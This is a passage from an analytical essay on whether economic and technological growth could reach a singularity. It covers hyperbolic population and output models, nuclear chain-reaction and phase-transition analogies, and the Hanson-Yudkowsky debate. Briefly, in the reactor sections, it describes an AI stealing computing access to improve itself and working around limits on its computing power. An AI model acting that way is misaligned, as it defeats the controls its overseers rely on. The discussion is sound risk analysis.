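Even for the past, the formula fits less well than it seems to. For the year 1 it gives about 95 million people, whereas Johansen and Sornette put the figure at roughly 300 million. This discrepancy barely affects measures such as the 99.91% above, because they depend on the error in the number of people rather than the percentage error. An error of 200 million counts the same for the year 1, when that was most of humanity, as for 1973, when it was 5%. The formula also puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and colleagues point this out themselves, and explain that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so early.

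The formula is easy to correct now that population growth has slowed. A hyperbola with an extra term that slows its growth after about 1980 stays within 9% of world population since the year 400, except between 1200 and 1400, and levels off at 10.2 billion. Before the slowdown, it is nearly the same as the pure hyperbola, as is any hyperbola modified to level off at a high value.

### From population to technology and output

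The French scholar François Meyer and the computer scientist Jacques Vallée extended this kind of analysis from population to technology and energy. Their paper, *The dynamics of long-term growth*, appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 1975, so the idea that technical progress might be hyperbolic was in print before Vinge used the word "singularity".

Series such as energy use are only partly independent evidence for a singularity, because the world's energy use is its population multiplied by energy use per person. If population follows a hyperbola, total energy use will accelerate towards the same date even if use per person stays constant. To show that technology accelerates separately, one would first have to divide such series by population.

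If income per head rises in proportion to population, because more people have more ideas, then total economic output rises with the square of population. When population grows hyperbolically, output therefore follows a quadratic hyperbola, with the square of the remaining time in the denominator. *A Compact Mathematical Model* finds that this curve describes world output between AD 1 and 1973 very well. The curve corresponds to p = 1.5 in the growth equation.

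The same work also fits an ordinary hyperbola to world output, which shows that a curve can fit past data very well and still be useless as a forecast almost immediately. The formula, 227,906 / (1987 − t) in billions of 1990 dollars, accounts for 99.56% of the variation, an excellent fit by the usual standards. But it gives an output for 1986 that is 14 times that of 1973, the last year in the data, and it becomes infinite in 1987.

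The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a more precise mechanism in 1993. He made two main assumptions, as *Law of hyperbolic growth of the human population* explains. The size of the population is proportional to the level of technology, and technology advances faster when there are more potential inventors. Let A be the level of technology and N the population. If everybody has the same chance of finding an idea, and each idea improves technology by a certain percentage, then

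dA/dt = gAN

Since N is proportional to A, the population grows at the same percentage rate as technology, so dN/dt = gN², which is the p = 2 hyperbola again. The first assumption is Malthus's, because it means that any gain in output supports more people instead of raising incomes.

Kremer compared population growth rates with population sizes over the past million years and found the two roughly proportional until recent centuries. He also compared regions, which does not require fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. If more people have more ideas, the most populous region should have advanced furthest. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order. This is better evidence for that idea than another close fit, although there are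 only four cases and the regions also differed in their crops and animals.

The mechanism also explains how the hyperbola could end. The first assumption stopped holding when people began turning higher output into higher incomes instead of more children, though the second may still hold today.

### One curve or several growth modes

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is the most careful attempt to fit a single curve to economic history. It uses estimates of gross world product, the total output of all countries, since 10,000 BCE. Roodman infers from these data how strongly the growth rate depends on the level of output. His model treats growth as partly random, so it gives a range of possible futures. In nearly all of them, output becomes infinite, and the median year for this is 2047. The May 2026 version of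 the paper still gives this date.

Roodman concludes that if the historical pattern continues, some sort of economic explosion will follow, most plausibly through AI, though he doesn't expect output to become infinite. He takes the model's tendency to explode as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable. This reading of the model is easier to defend than the date the model predicts.

One reason to be wary of the date is that the historical series is smoother than the model predicts. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions for them, but in a well-calibrated model only a fifth would. This is perhaps because scholars filled the gaps between a few rough estimates with smooth lines.

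The second is that growth has not sped up recently. *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015) finds that world output grew roughly exponentially from 1960 to 2014. Roodman's estimate of the exponent corresponds to p = 1.55. In a smooth equation with that exponent, an economy growing at 3% a year would reach infinite output in 61 years. The median date was only 27 years away in 2020, which would require growth of almost 7% by then. The comparison is rough because Roodman's model is not smooth, but it suggests that the date depends on growth returning to a trend it has already fallen below. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043, and that growth has not increased since about 1880.

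Hanson describes the same history as a series of periods of exponential growth, with short transitions between them at the beginning of farming and at the Industrial Revolution. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* notes that his doubling times come from educated guesses by economic historians. The economy would double every three months instead of every 15 years if the next transition sped up growth as much as the last one did, or every 20 days if it matched the nearly 280-fold speedup from hunting to farming.

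These two transitions are a very small sample from which to predict the size of a third, and they don't show when it would happen. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, derived a date from a different argument. In the normal, slow mode, people's preference for consuming much of their income now limits growth. If a technology offered high enough returns, people would invest nearly everything they could, and only the world's total wealth would limit investment. Hanson estimated from historical trends that the economy might enter this fast mode around 2150.

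A hyperbola and a series of growth modes can match in the distant past and the present but differ in between. With Roodman's exponent, each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, so a sixtyfold fall in the doubling time takes nearly 11 doublings, during which output grows about 1,700-fold. With Hanson's modes, nearly all of the fall happens around the Industrial Revolution. Determining which is right requires the early data, which are the least reliable.

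Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the claim, which he attributes to Kremer, that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. This pattern is the p = 2 hyperbola. Garfinkel argues that the figures for early periods are too close to guesswork to support the claim, and that a few separate changes in growth rate could explain the record as well as one continuous acceleration could.

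Roodman replied in the comments that it hardly matters whether growth was exactly proportional to size, because any p above 1 leads to a singularity if one extends the curve, and his own estimate is well above 1. He is right about the mathematics, but this doesn't answer the criticism. If history consists of exponential modes, p is 1 within each of them, and none of them leads to a singularity. A single curve fitted across several modes will still have an average p above 1, because each mode is faster than the last. So one would expect an estimate of 1.55 under either account. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* takes Roodman's side overall, and it seems fair in calling the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth.

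Growth would visibly speed up for decades before an explosion on Roodman's hyperbolic curve, but it might be steady before one of Hanson's transitions to a new growth mode. The steady growth of recent decades is therefore evidence against an explosion on Roodman's curve, but it is weak evidence about whether one of Hanson's transitions is near.

### Testing the mechanism instead of the curve

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. For most of the last 10,000 years, higher output led to more people, more people had more ideas, and growth accelerated. After the demographic transition, higher output no longer produced more people, and income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. This explanation fits the facts. A fitted curve can show that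 growth was faster than exponential over some period, and roughly how strong the feedback was. It can't identify the link that produced the feedback or show whether that link still works, and a forecast of a break depends on both. Li and colleagues write that hyperbolic growth is now back "as a hypothesis about software", with AI systems taking the place of population growth in the feedback.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such a change in economic statistics. In his model, published in 2015, the path of growth depends mainly on how easily information, meaning computers and what they produce, can replace ordinary inputs such as labour. If it replaces them easily, ever cheaper computing can drive ever faster growth; otherwise, the inputs that remain scarce will limit growth.

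The table gives a simple example in which output depends equally on information and on all other inputs, both start at 1, and only information increases. It uses a standard production function with an elasticity of substitution (which measures how easily one input replaces the other) of 2 when substitution is easy and ½ when it is hard.

| Amount of information | Output, easy to substitute | Information's share of income | Output, hard to substitute | Information's share of income |
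|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.25 | 67% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 100 | 30 | 91% | 1.98 | 1% |

Output can never exceed 2 in the hard case, however much information there is, but has no limit in the easy case. Because output rises in both cases at first, it takes a while to tell from output alone which one applies. But the share of income that goes to information moves in opposite directions in the two cases from the beginning. Statistics of this kind can give a warning while total growth still looks normal, which von Foerster's world totals could not do.

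Nordhaus ran several tests and concluded that the singularity is not near. Kendiukhov objects that the tests do not distinguish growth that becomes infinite at a finite date from growth that only speeds up a lot. For most practical purposes this is an advantage, because a large acceleration would matter even if the equation describing it never reached infinity. A more serious limitation is that Nordhaus's data end before the AI systems of the 2020s. His result describes an economy in which computers were still poor substitutes for most work, and economists would have to repeat the tests to find out whether that has changed.

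## The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

Physicists can measure the feedback in a nuclear chain reaction directly and calculate in advance whether the reaction will grow or die out, whereas economists have to infer the feedback between people, ideas and output from rough statistics. Turing compared minds to such a reaction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), eight years before Good's lecture at IBM. Yudkowsky later used the first nuclear reactor to explain what might happen when AI improves itself.

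### Turing's atomic pile

Turing was answering an objection by Ada Lovelace, who had written in the nineteenth century that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On this view, a machine responds to an idea and then stops, like a piano string that goes quiet after the hammer strikes it. Turing also compared the machine to an atomic pile, then the name for a nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

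Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a small proportion were supercritical, so that one idea might lead to a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He only asked about machines, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He admitted that the passage was not a convincing argument and called it a recitation "tending to produce belief".

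Turing's chain consists of ideas within one mind, and it doesn't make that mind more intelligent, whereas each machine in Good's intelligence explosion designs a better one. Turing's supercritical people also differ from an atomic pile above critical size, in which the reaction grows until something breaks. People finish the theory, lose interest or run out of time, so the average number of new ideas that each idea produces must eventually fall below one.

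### The multiplication factor

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and, on average, about 2.4 new neutrons. Some of these escape from the pile, other materials absorb some, and the rest may split more nuclei. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new fissions that one fission causes. If the generation time T is the average time from one fission to the next, then N₀ fissions in the first generation become

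N = N₀k^(t/T)

after a time t. The next table starts with 1,000 fissions and compares values of k just below and just above 1.

| k | After 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9994 | 942 | 549 | 2 or 3 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.0006 | 1,062 | 1,822 | about 403,000 |

Neutrons near the surface of a pile are more likely to escape. As the pile grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes and k rises, reaching 1 at the critical size.

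The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first pile to pass this point in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. It consisted of layers of graphite bricks, with uranium in every other layer. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official report on the atomic bomb project, states that tests had suggested k would be between 1.03 and 1.07 in an infinitely large pile of these materials. In the real pile, with all neutron absorbers removed, k was about 1.0006. Escaping neutrons accounted for most of the difference.

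The team could predict the critical size because even a subcritical pile multiplies the few neutrons that uranium gives off spontaneously. Each of them starts a chain with an average length of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k). That is 10 fissions if k is 0.9, 100 if it is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. The neutron count therefore heads towards infinity as k approaches 1. Since it is hard to see on a graph where a curve will become infinite, the team plotted the reciprocal of the count, corrected for the size of the pile, against the number of layers. This gave a falling line, which would reach zero at the critical layer. (At that layer the count does not actually become infinite. It just keeps rising instead of settling at a steady level.)

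Von Foerster's doomsday forecast is the same kind of extrapolation. The reciprocal of a hyperbola is a straight line, so his date is roughly when a line through the reciprocals of past world populations reaches zero. Fermi's line gave the right layer and von Foerster's date was wrong because the physicists had better grounds for extending their line, not because it fitted better. Fermi's team had built 30 smaller test piles, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). They knew why the line was falling and that one more layer of the same bricks would work like the last. Von Foerster had no comparable reason to expect that families in 2000 would behave like families in 1900.

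On 2 December 1942, the team pulled the last control rod, which absorbed neutrons, out of the pile in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had said it would. Before the final step he predicted that it would keep climbing. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the doubling time as two minutes. The power reached about half a watt before the team shut the pile down. (The U.S. Department of Energy has the reaction running for 28 minutes, but Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives only 4.5.)

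### Delayed neutrons

With k at 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. If that took two minutes, the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second. This is surprisingly long, because most neutrons in a reactor cause another fission or are lost within a tiny fraction of that time.

Fewer than one neutron in a hundred makes the difference. Most neutrons are "prompt", which means that they come out at the moment of fission. The rest are "delayed" and come from fragments of the split nucleus, which take seconds or minutes to decay. In an example from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a prompt generation takes 0.00005 seconds, a delayed one takes 12.5 seconds, and 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed. The average generation time is then

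0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 = 0.0813 seconds

This is about 1,600 times as long as it would be without the delayed neutrons. BYU's *Lecture 19 notes*, from a course on reactors, show the difference for an operator. With k at 1.001, the number of neutrons would grow 117-fold in one second if all were prompt, but with delayed neutrons it grows by only 1.2%.

Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it cannot continue without them. Yudkowsky calculates that k in the Chicago pile was 0.9946 for the prompt neutrons alone. Their chains would have died out, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons appeared. If k for prompt neutrons alone rises above 1, the reactor is "prompt critical" and the reaction can grow without the delayed ones. A further rise of only about 0.6% in k would have brought the pile's prompt k to 1.0006, and its output would have doubled every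 tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency works out a slightly stronger case, in which the number of neutrons would grow sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and by a factor of about 10^87 in a full second. The reaction would end long before that because no reactor contains nearly enough fuel.

A reactor therefore has two thresholds. At k = 1, sustained growth becomes possible, but it can be very slow. Smyth reports that the neutron count in the Chicago pile took about four hours to double when the control rod was one centimetre past the critical position. At a k of about 1.007, growth becomes too fast for anyone to control with a rod.

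Fermi's team knew about the delayed neutrons before they started. By May 1942, physicists had bombarded uranium oxide with neutrons from a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, then switched the cyclotron off and counted the neutrons still coming out of the oxide. Smyth writes that they found about 1% of the neutrons were delayed by at least a hundredth of a second. The later handbook figure is lower, but either share gives operators time to push a rod back in.

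### What the thresholds do to growth

None of the four kinds of discontinuity has to occur when k passes 1. The neutron count doesn't jump or become infinite, its growth rate can pass gradually from slightly negative to slightly positive, and Fermi predicted what would happen. Only the long-run outcome changes sharply. In the table above, the count changes by only 6% in the first 100 generations, or about ten seconds, falling if k is below 1 and rising if it is above.

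The second threshold is closer to what people mean by a sudden break, because a small increase in k there can speed up growth more than a thousandfold. Even so, the count still follows a smooth curve.

If k and the generation time are constant, growth is exponential, which is the p = 1 case of the growth equation. A larger k makes the exponential steeper but does not produce a finite-time singularity. By Ord's theorem, such a singularity would require generation times that shrink towards zero, but having more neutrons in a pile does not make them travel faster.

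Even in an atomic bomb, the chain reaction follows an ordinary exponential until the fuel runs short. Yudkowsky suggests a k of around 2.3 for a bomb, meaning that each fission causes an average of 2.3 more. At that rate, a single fission would lead to the splitting of every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 after about 67 generations, and more than half of the nuclei would split in the last generation. The whole process would take less than a millionth of a second.

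In practice, the heat blows a bomb's fuel apart, so more neutrons escape and k drops below 1 while much of the uranium is still intact. The IAEA notes that operators of some research reactors deliberately make them prompt critical to produce a short pulse. The special fuel in these reactors lowers k as it heats up, which ends the pulse without an explosion. The starting value of k therefore does not determine how large a chain reaction becomes, just as you cannot tell a logistic curve's ceiling from its early growth.

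### Chance in branching chains

The multiplication factor, k, is an average, so a single chain can die out even when k is above 1. Suppose each fission has a 60% chance of causing two more and otherwise causes none. Then k is 1.2, but a chain that starts with one fission dies out two times out of three. If k is only 1.0006, it dies out about 99.9% of the time. The reaction in the Chicago pile could still grow because the pile always contained a great many chains, and the few that survived grew enough to outweigh those that died out.

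Mathematicians call this a branching process. Ulam and David Hawkins wrote a report on such processes at Los Alamos in 1944, and Good published a paper in 1949 on the number of individuals in a "cascade process", another name for a branching process. Both men knew the mathematics of chain reactions years before Ulam wrote of a singularity and Good of an explosion. That makes a connection plausible, but it is not evidence that either of them was thinking of this work. Good also need not have taken the phrase "critical size" from Turing, since it was already in Smyth's official report of 1945.

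In the model by Li and colleagues, bad luck can only delay progress, whereas in a branching process it can end the chain for good. If AI projects behaved like the chains in the example with k at 1.2, a single project would fail two times out of three, but the chance of ten independent projects all failing would be less than 2%.

### Yudkowsky's reactor

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses the Chicago pile to argue that one more repetition of the same step can greatly change how a process behaves. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between layers 56 and 57. Someone without his theory might have expected 57 layers to behave much like 56. On this argument, a long record of modest gains from AI research does not show that the next modest gain will also have modest effects, because it may be the one that allows improvements to sustain themselves.

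Yudkowsky also gives a reason why k might be much higher for AI than for people. Humans have used the gains from farming, science and computers to make better tools, but they have not been able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or make their basic mental algorithms more efficient. An AI might be able to do all of these things to itself, and it could do some of them quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing access to more computers. Yudkowsky calls such an AI "prompt critical" because it does not have to wait for anyone to build a new chip factory.

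His 2013 paper describes three possible outcomes:

- **k below 1.** Improvements fizzle out. This would happen if the gain from a given amount of mental work were only its logarithm. For example, 1,000 units of work would yield a gain of 6.9 units, but adding that gain to the original work would raise the yield by less than 0.007.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy.
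- **Prompt k well above 1.** A single AI rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people.

Yudkowsky does not claim that the reactor shows which outcome is right. He notes that uranium atoms are not intelligent and says that he intends "no argument by analogy". His example shows that steady past behaviour does not rule out a threshold just ahead, but it gives no reason to believe that there is one. The same example could be applied to any technology that has so far improved slowly.

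Some early readers of the 2008 essay disagreed about who in this debate was in Fermi's position. One thought it was Hanson, who used established economic theory to argue that an explosion was unlikely, while Yudkowsky mostly warned that theories can fail. Another replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism he could test, whereas Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, and added that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either. That seems a fair description of both sides at the time.

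Yudkowsky describes the world economy as having a k only slightly above 1, because it has grown at a roughly steady rate. But k depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as on the growth rate. An economy that grows by 3% a year has a k of 1.03 if a round takes one year, and a k of 2.1 if it takes 25 years. If AI shortened the round from 25 years to one and left k at 2.1, the economy would more than double every year without crossing any threshold in k.

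The generation time may therefore be the more useful part of the comparison. Human science and industry have grown for centuries, so they are already supercritical in this sense. What AI might change is how long they have to wait for the slow steps. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or helps to build more chips. Software is the quickest to change, so it is the best candidate for the prompt neutrons. If software improvements could sustain themselves while the supply of chips stayed fixed, the slower loops would no longer set the pace. If not, growth would have to wait for them, however quickly each program could be rewritten. (Whether AI research is near this point depends on measurements of its returns, which the reactor cannot supply.)

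### Hanson's objection

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject online in 2008 and later published the exchange as a book. Hanson's main objection is that innovation consists of many small gains spread over many parties, so no single AI is likely to get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky summarises Hanson as holding that no one contributes more than a tiny fraction of all progress in computer science, and that this would not change when machines became as capable as people. The economy as a whole would still grow much faster in this summary, which Hanson had not confirmed was fair, with a doubling time of between a month and a year.

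If most follow-on improvements happen at other firms, any single firm would be like a reactor pile below the critical size. Suppose each improvement leads to an average of 1.5 others, but nine out of ten of these happen at other firms, which copy the idea, buy the product or hire the people who made it. Within the original firm, k is only 0.15, so a series of improvements would soon die out without outside help. Across the industry, k is 1.5, so progress accelerates everywhere at once.

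So Hanson's objection is about where an explosion could happen, and it leaves open whether the world as a whole could have one. It is strongest if ideas spread easily. If a laboratory can keep its improvements secret and build on them, fewer escape and its own k is higher. An AI that improves its own code could also use each improvement immediately, while a competitor would first have to find out about it and adapt it to a different system.

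As in the model by Li and colleagues, many small gains would make an explosion less surprising but would not prevent it. Each neutron in the Chicago pile also contributed only a tiny amount to the chain reaction.

Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off. In a discussion of his *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. A compiler that optimises itself will run faster, but it will still make the same optimisations, so a second round brings no further gain. He thought an explosion required something stronger, which he described as replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y). In the first equation, progress depends only on elapsed time, while in the second its speed depends on the level already reached. If F is the exponential function and y starts at zero, y becomes infinite after one unit of time. If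 F is bounded, y can never grow faster than a straight line. The reply was that it is an open question which AIs, if any, would follow the second equation.

The comparison with a reactor also doesn't support the second equation, because a neutron in the thousandth generation is no better at splitting uranium than one in the first. Good's argument depends on later machines being better designers than earlier ones, so k would have to rise, or the generation time fall, as the machines improved.

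### Counterparts in technology

| In the reactor | In technology | How well it corresponds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron | an idea or improvement | **No clear counterpart**, because improvements differ in size and kind |
| Fuel | improvements that nobody has found yet | **No clear counterpart**, because nobody can count them |
| k | further improvements that one improvement leads to | definable, but there is no agreed unit |
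| Generation time | time from one improvement to the next ones it makes possible | good, though it differs between feedback loops and may change |
| Escaping neutrons | improvements that mainly help other firms | fairly good |
| Delayed neutrons | improvements that require new chips or factories | fairly good |
| Control rod | limits on computing power or on what an AI may do | **No clear counterpart** if the AI can work around them |

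Because improvements have no common unit, counting them can be misleading. Suppose each improvement leads to two others, each only a third as valuable. The number of improvements doubles every generation, so k is 2 by that count. If the first is worth 1, their total value is 1 + ⅔ + 4/9 + …, which never exceeds 3 however long the chain continues. This cannot happen in a reactor, where every fission releases about the same amount of energy. The number of papers, patents or changes to a program could therefore grow explosively while progress was coming to an end.

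Yudkowsky saw part of this problem in 2008. He wrote that discoveries have no common unit, and that nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code repeatedly. He thought one could still estimate an average k from a distance if self-improvements came regularly enough. That might work for measuring an explosion under way, but predicting one would require knowing how the value of new improvements will change.

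The fuel is even harder to estimate. Fermi's team could weigh their uranium, but researchers can't measure how many useful ideas remain to be found. Some improvements reveal others that nobody had thought of, and more computing power or data may also make new ones possible. If new improvements appear faster than researchers use up the existing ones, a chain could continue far longer than its first few steps suggest, but if they appear more slowly, k will fall as the easy improvements run out.

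The comparison also understates the difficulty of controlling an AI. Any one of the cadmium strips could bring the Chicago pile below the critical point, and, as Yudkowsky points out, the bricks did not try to push the rod back out. A sufficiently capable AI might look for a way around a limit on its computing power if the limit kept it from its goal. Fermi could also withdraw the rod a few inches at a time and check his calculations before going further. An AI developer could proceed in similar steps, but without an equivalent of Fermi's theory would not know how close the next step came to either threshold.

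## The comparison with a phase transition

Fermi could calculate when his pile would become critical because he had a theory of neutrons. Thirty-three years earlier, the American historian Henry Adams had used the chemistry of ice, water and steam to try to calculate when human thought would reach its own critical points. Almost half a century before Ulam wrote of a singularity, Adams's essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909) gave a year for the end of the process.

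### Adams's square roots

Ice, liquid water and steam are three phases of one substance. In the 1870s the physicist Willard Gibbs worked out how many phases can exist side by side at a given temperature and pressure. Adams treated human thought as a substance that also passes from phase to phase. He kept volume as a variable but replaced pressure with "attraction", roughly the pull of nature's forces on the mind, and temperature with acceleration, and he did not measure any of the three.

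Adams's dates come from a separate assumption, the "law of squares", under which the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of its speed in the phase before, and each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. The Mechanical Phase began around 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and lasted 300 years, so the Religious Phase before it had lasted 90,000. The Electric Phase would last about 17 and a half years, until 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last about four and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the Mechanical Phase went on for another century, thought would reach that limit in about 2025. After that, thought might stand still indefinitely, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as the change of water to vapour.

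Adams wrote that he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", but the rule would fail even as a guess, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit it is measured in.

| Unit | Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Electric Phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 3,600 | 60 (5 years) | 1905 |
| Years | 300 | 17.3 | 1917 |
| Centuries | 3 | 1.73 (173 years) | 2073 |
| Millennia | 0.3 | 0.55 (548 years) | about 2448 |

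The Electric and Ethereal phases would both have ended before Adams finished the essay in January 1909 if he had counted in months. Counting in millennia would make each phase longer than the last, so history would slow down.

The rule doesn't lead to a final date either. Repeated square roots of 300 give 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1, then approach 1 without going below it. From the late 1920s, a new phase would begin roughly once a year for ever. By Ord's theorem, steps like these cannot produce a finite-time singularity, because their total length is infinite. Adams reached a limit in 1921 only because he had no further phase to put after the Ethereal one.

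Gibbs's theory could not have supplied the dates, because it describes substances in equilibrium and has no time variable. Adams himself noted that a solid may take a very long time to reach a new equilibrium.

### What changes at a phase transition

Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The *control variable*, such as temperature, is changed from outside the system. The *order parameter*, such as density or magnetisation, measures the system's collective state. The transition happens at a critical value of the control variable.

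In a first-order transition, as Kadanoff (2010) explains in *Theories of Matter*, the order parameter jumps. When water boils at normal pressure, its density falls by a factor of about 1,600. In a continuous transition, the order parameter changes without a jump. As a magnetised piece of iron heats up, its magnetisation falls gradually to zero at about 770°C and stays at zero above that. Only the slope of the magnetisation curve changes abruptly at that temperature.

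Even a first-order transition is abrupt only in relation to the control variable, and it may be slow in time. Water at 0°C has to lose a lot of heat to freeze, so a freezer that removes heat at a constant rate takes as long to turn it all to ice as it took to cool it from 80°C to 0°C. Density therefore jumps when plotted against temperature, even though the water freezes gradually.

The start of a first-order transition can also be hard to predict. Very pure water can stay liquid down to nearly −40°C (supercooling), because ice crystals below a certain size melt again. A speck of dust may set off freezing at any temperature between that and 0°C, and the ice then doesn't melt until it warms back to 0°C. Physicists call this dependence on the direction of change hysteresis. So someone who knows both the freezing point and the current temperature exactly may still not know when the water will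 freeze.

Strictly speaking, no finite amount of matter has a discontinuity. Physicists calculate its properties from a sum with one smooth term for each possible arrangement of the particles. A finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, so only an infinite sum can have a jump or a corner. Kadanoff calls this the "extended singularity theorem". According to his *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009), the magnetisation of a small magnet passes slowly and continuously through zero as the external field is reversed.

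A toy model shows how the sharpness of a transition depends on the number of particles. Suppose that N particles must all be in state 1 or all in state 2, and that x measures the distance from the critical value. The chance of state 2 is then 1/(1 + e^(−Nx)). With 100 particles, this chance goes from 1% to 99% as x rises from −0.046 to 0.046. With 10^24 particles, about as many molecules as in two tablespoons of water, the same change happens over a range of x that is 10^22 times narrower. Real boiling may therefore be "a very steep continuous change", as *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) puts it, that nobody could distinguish from a jump in practice. But if the particles in a social phase transition are two hundred countries or a few thousand firms, the change would be visibly spread out.

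In the theory of continuous transitions, a quantity does become infinite at the critical value. For iron, that quantity is its sensitivity to a magnetic field, which grows without limit close to 770°C as ever weaker fields become enough to magnetise it. Kendiukhov uses an infinite level of AI to model a phase transition, and Johansen and Sornette compare the infinity in their growth curves to a critical point. These comparisons are loose, because in a growth curve the level itself becomes infinite at a particular time, whereas in iron the sensitivity becomes infinite at a particular temperature, where the magnetisation is close to zero.

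### A network that suddenly connects

A random network can be made by joining random pairs from a large number of nodes. The average number of links per node is c, where each link counts for both of the nodes it joins. When c is small, the network consists of many small clusters. In 1960, as *Introduction to graphs* recounts, the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that the network's structure changes at c = 1. Above that value, a single giant cluster contains a fixed share S of all the nodes, however large the network is.

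The size of this share follows from a short argument. A node is outside the giant cluster only if none of its links leads into it. On average, cS of its links do lead into it, and with random links the chance that none does is e^(−cS). So 1 − S = e^(−cS), or

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation. A second solution exists only if the right-hand side is steeper than the left at S = 0, which requires c to be above 1. The table also gives the average size of the cluster around a node outside the giant cluster, using a formula from *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*.

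| Links per node (c) | Share in the giant cluster (S) | Average cluster size for the other nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 10.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.7 |

This is a continuous transition, with c as the control variable and S as the order parameter. S rises from zero without a jump, but steeply, by about two percentage points for each increase of 0.01 in c. The ordinary clusters are largest near the threshold. Below it, their average size is 1/(1 − c), the same formula as for the length of a chain in a subcritical pile. The threshold is k = 1 in another form, because each new node reached by following links outwards leads to c more on average.

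The network also shows the effect of finite size. At exactly c = 1, the largest cluster in a network of n nodes has on the order of n^(2/3) members, which is about a tenth of a network of 1,000 nodes but only a thousandth of a network of a billion. The smaller network therefore already looks partly connected at the threshold.

The critical value of 1 holds only if the links are random. If every node has exactly one link, the average is also 1, but the network consists entirely of pairs. If a tenth of the nodes have four links each and the rest have none, a giant cluster forms within that tenth although the average is only 0.4. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions* gives the general condition that nodes must have, on average, more neighbours two steps away than one step away. Counting the links in a real network without checking how they are distributed could therefore lead to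 a badly wrong threshold.

### Kapitza and the end of explosive population growth

Von Foerster's hyperbola stopped fitting world population when birth rates fell, and the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza built a theory around this change. *Paradoxes of Growth* (2020), a translation of his book that spells his name Kapitsa, describes a "critical transition from explosive growth to constant quantity". For more than a million years, population in Kapitza's model follows a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2000. It leaves this curve because people cannot respond faster than their lifespan allows, a limit the model represents by a time of 45 years. Population then levels off at 10 to 12 billion.

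On a pure hyperbola, the number of people added each year is proportional to 1/(time left)². Kapitza's equation replaces this with 1/((time left)² + 45²), which stays finite when the time left is zero. Under his equation, half of all population growth, past and future, takes place in the 90 years from 1955 to 2045. That period is short on a scale of a million years, but longer than most people live.

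Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, asks whether the change is a true phase transition or only a "dynamic crossover", in which one influence on growth gradually outweighs another. A later version of the argument, *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, states that the change is "actually a phase transition". The difference would matter for forecasts, because a crossover needs neither a critical value nor a collective change of state.

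The timing of the decline in birth rates does not show whether it was a phase transition. The long gap between France and most other countries looks like a series of separate changes, but new habits could also spread from one country to the next in a single transition, as ice spreads from the shore of a lake. Hysteresis would be a better test. If low birth rates are a distinct phase, they should persist even when the conditions that caused them are reversed, whereas in a simple crossover they should rise again.

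The comparison has not yet helped anyone predict the change. Income, child mortality and schooling are all plausible control variables, but birth rates have started to fall at very different levels of each. Kapitza's theory also came decades after the growth rate had peaked. Even if this transition was a phase transition, it ended an acceleration, so it is no precedent for a sudden speed-up.
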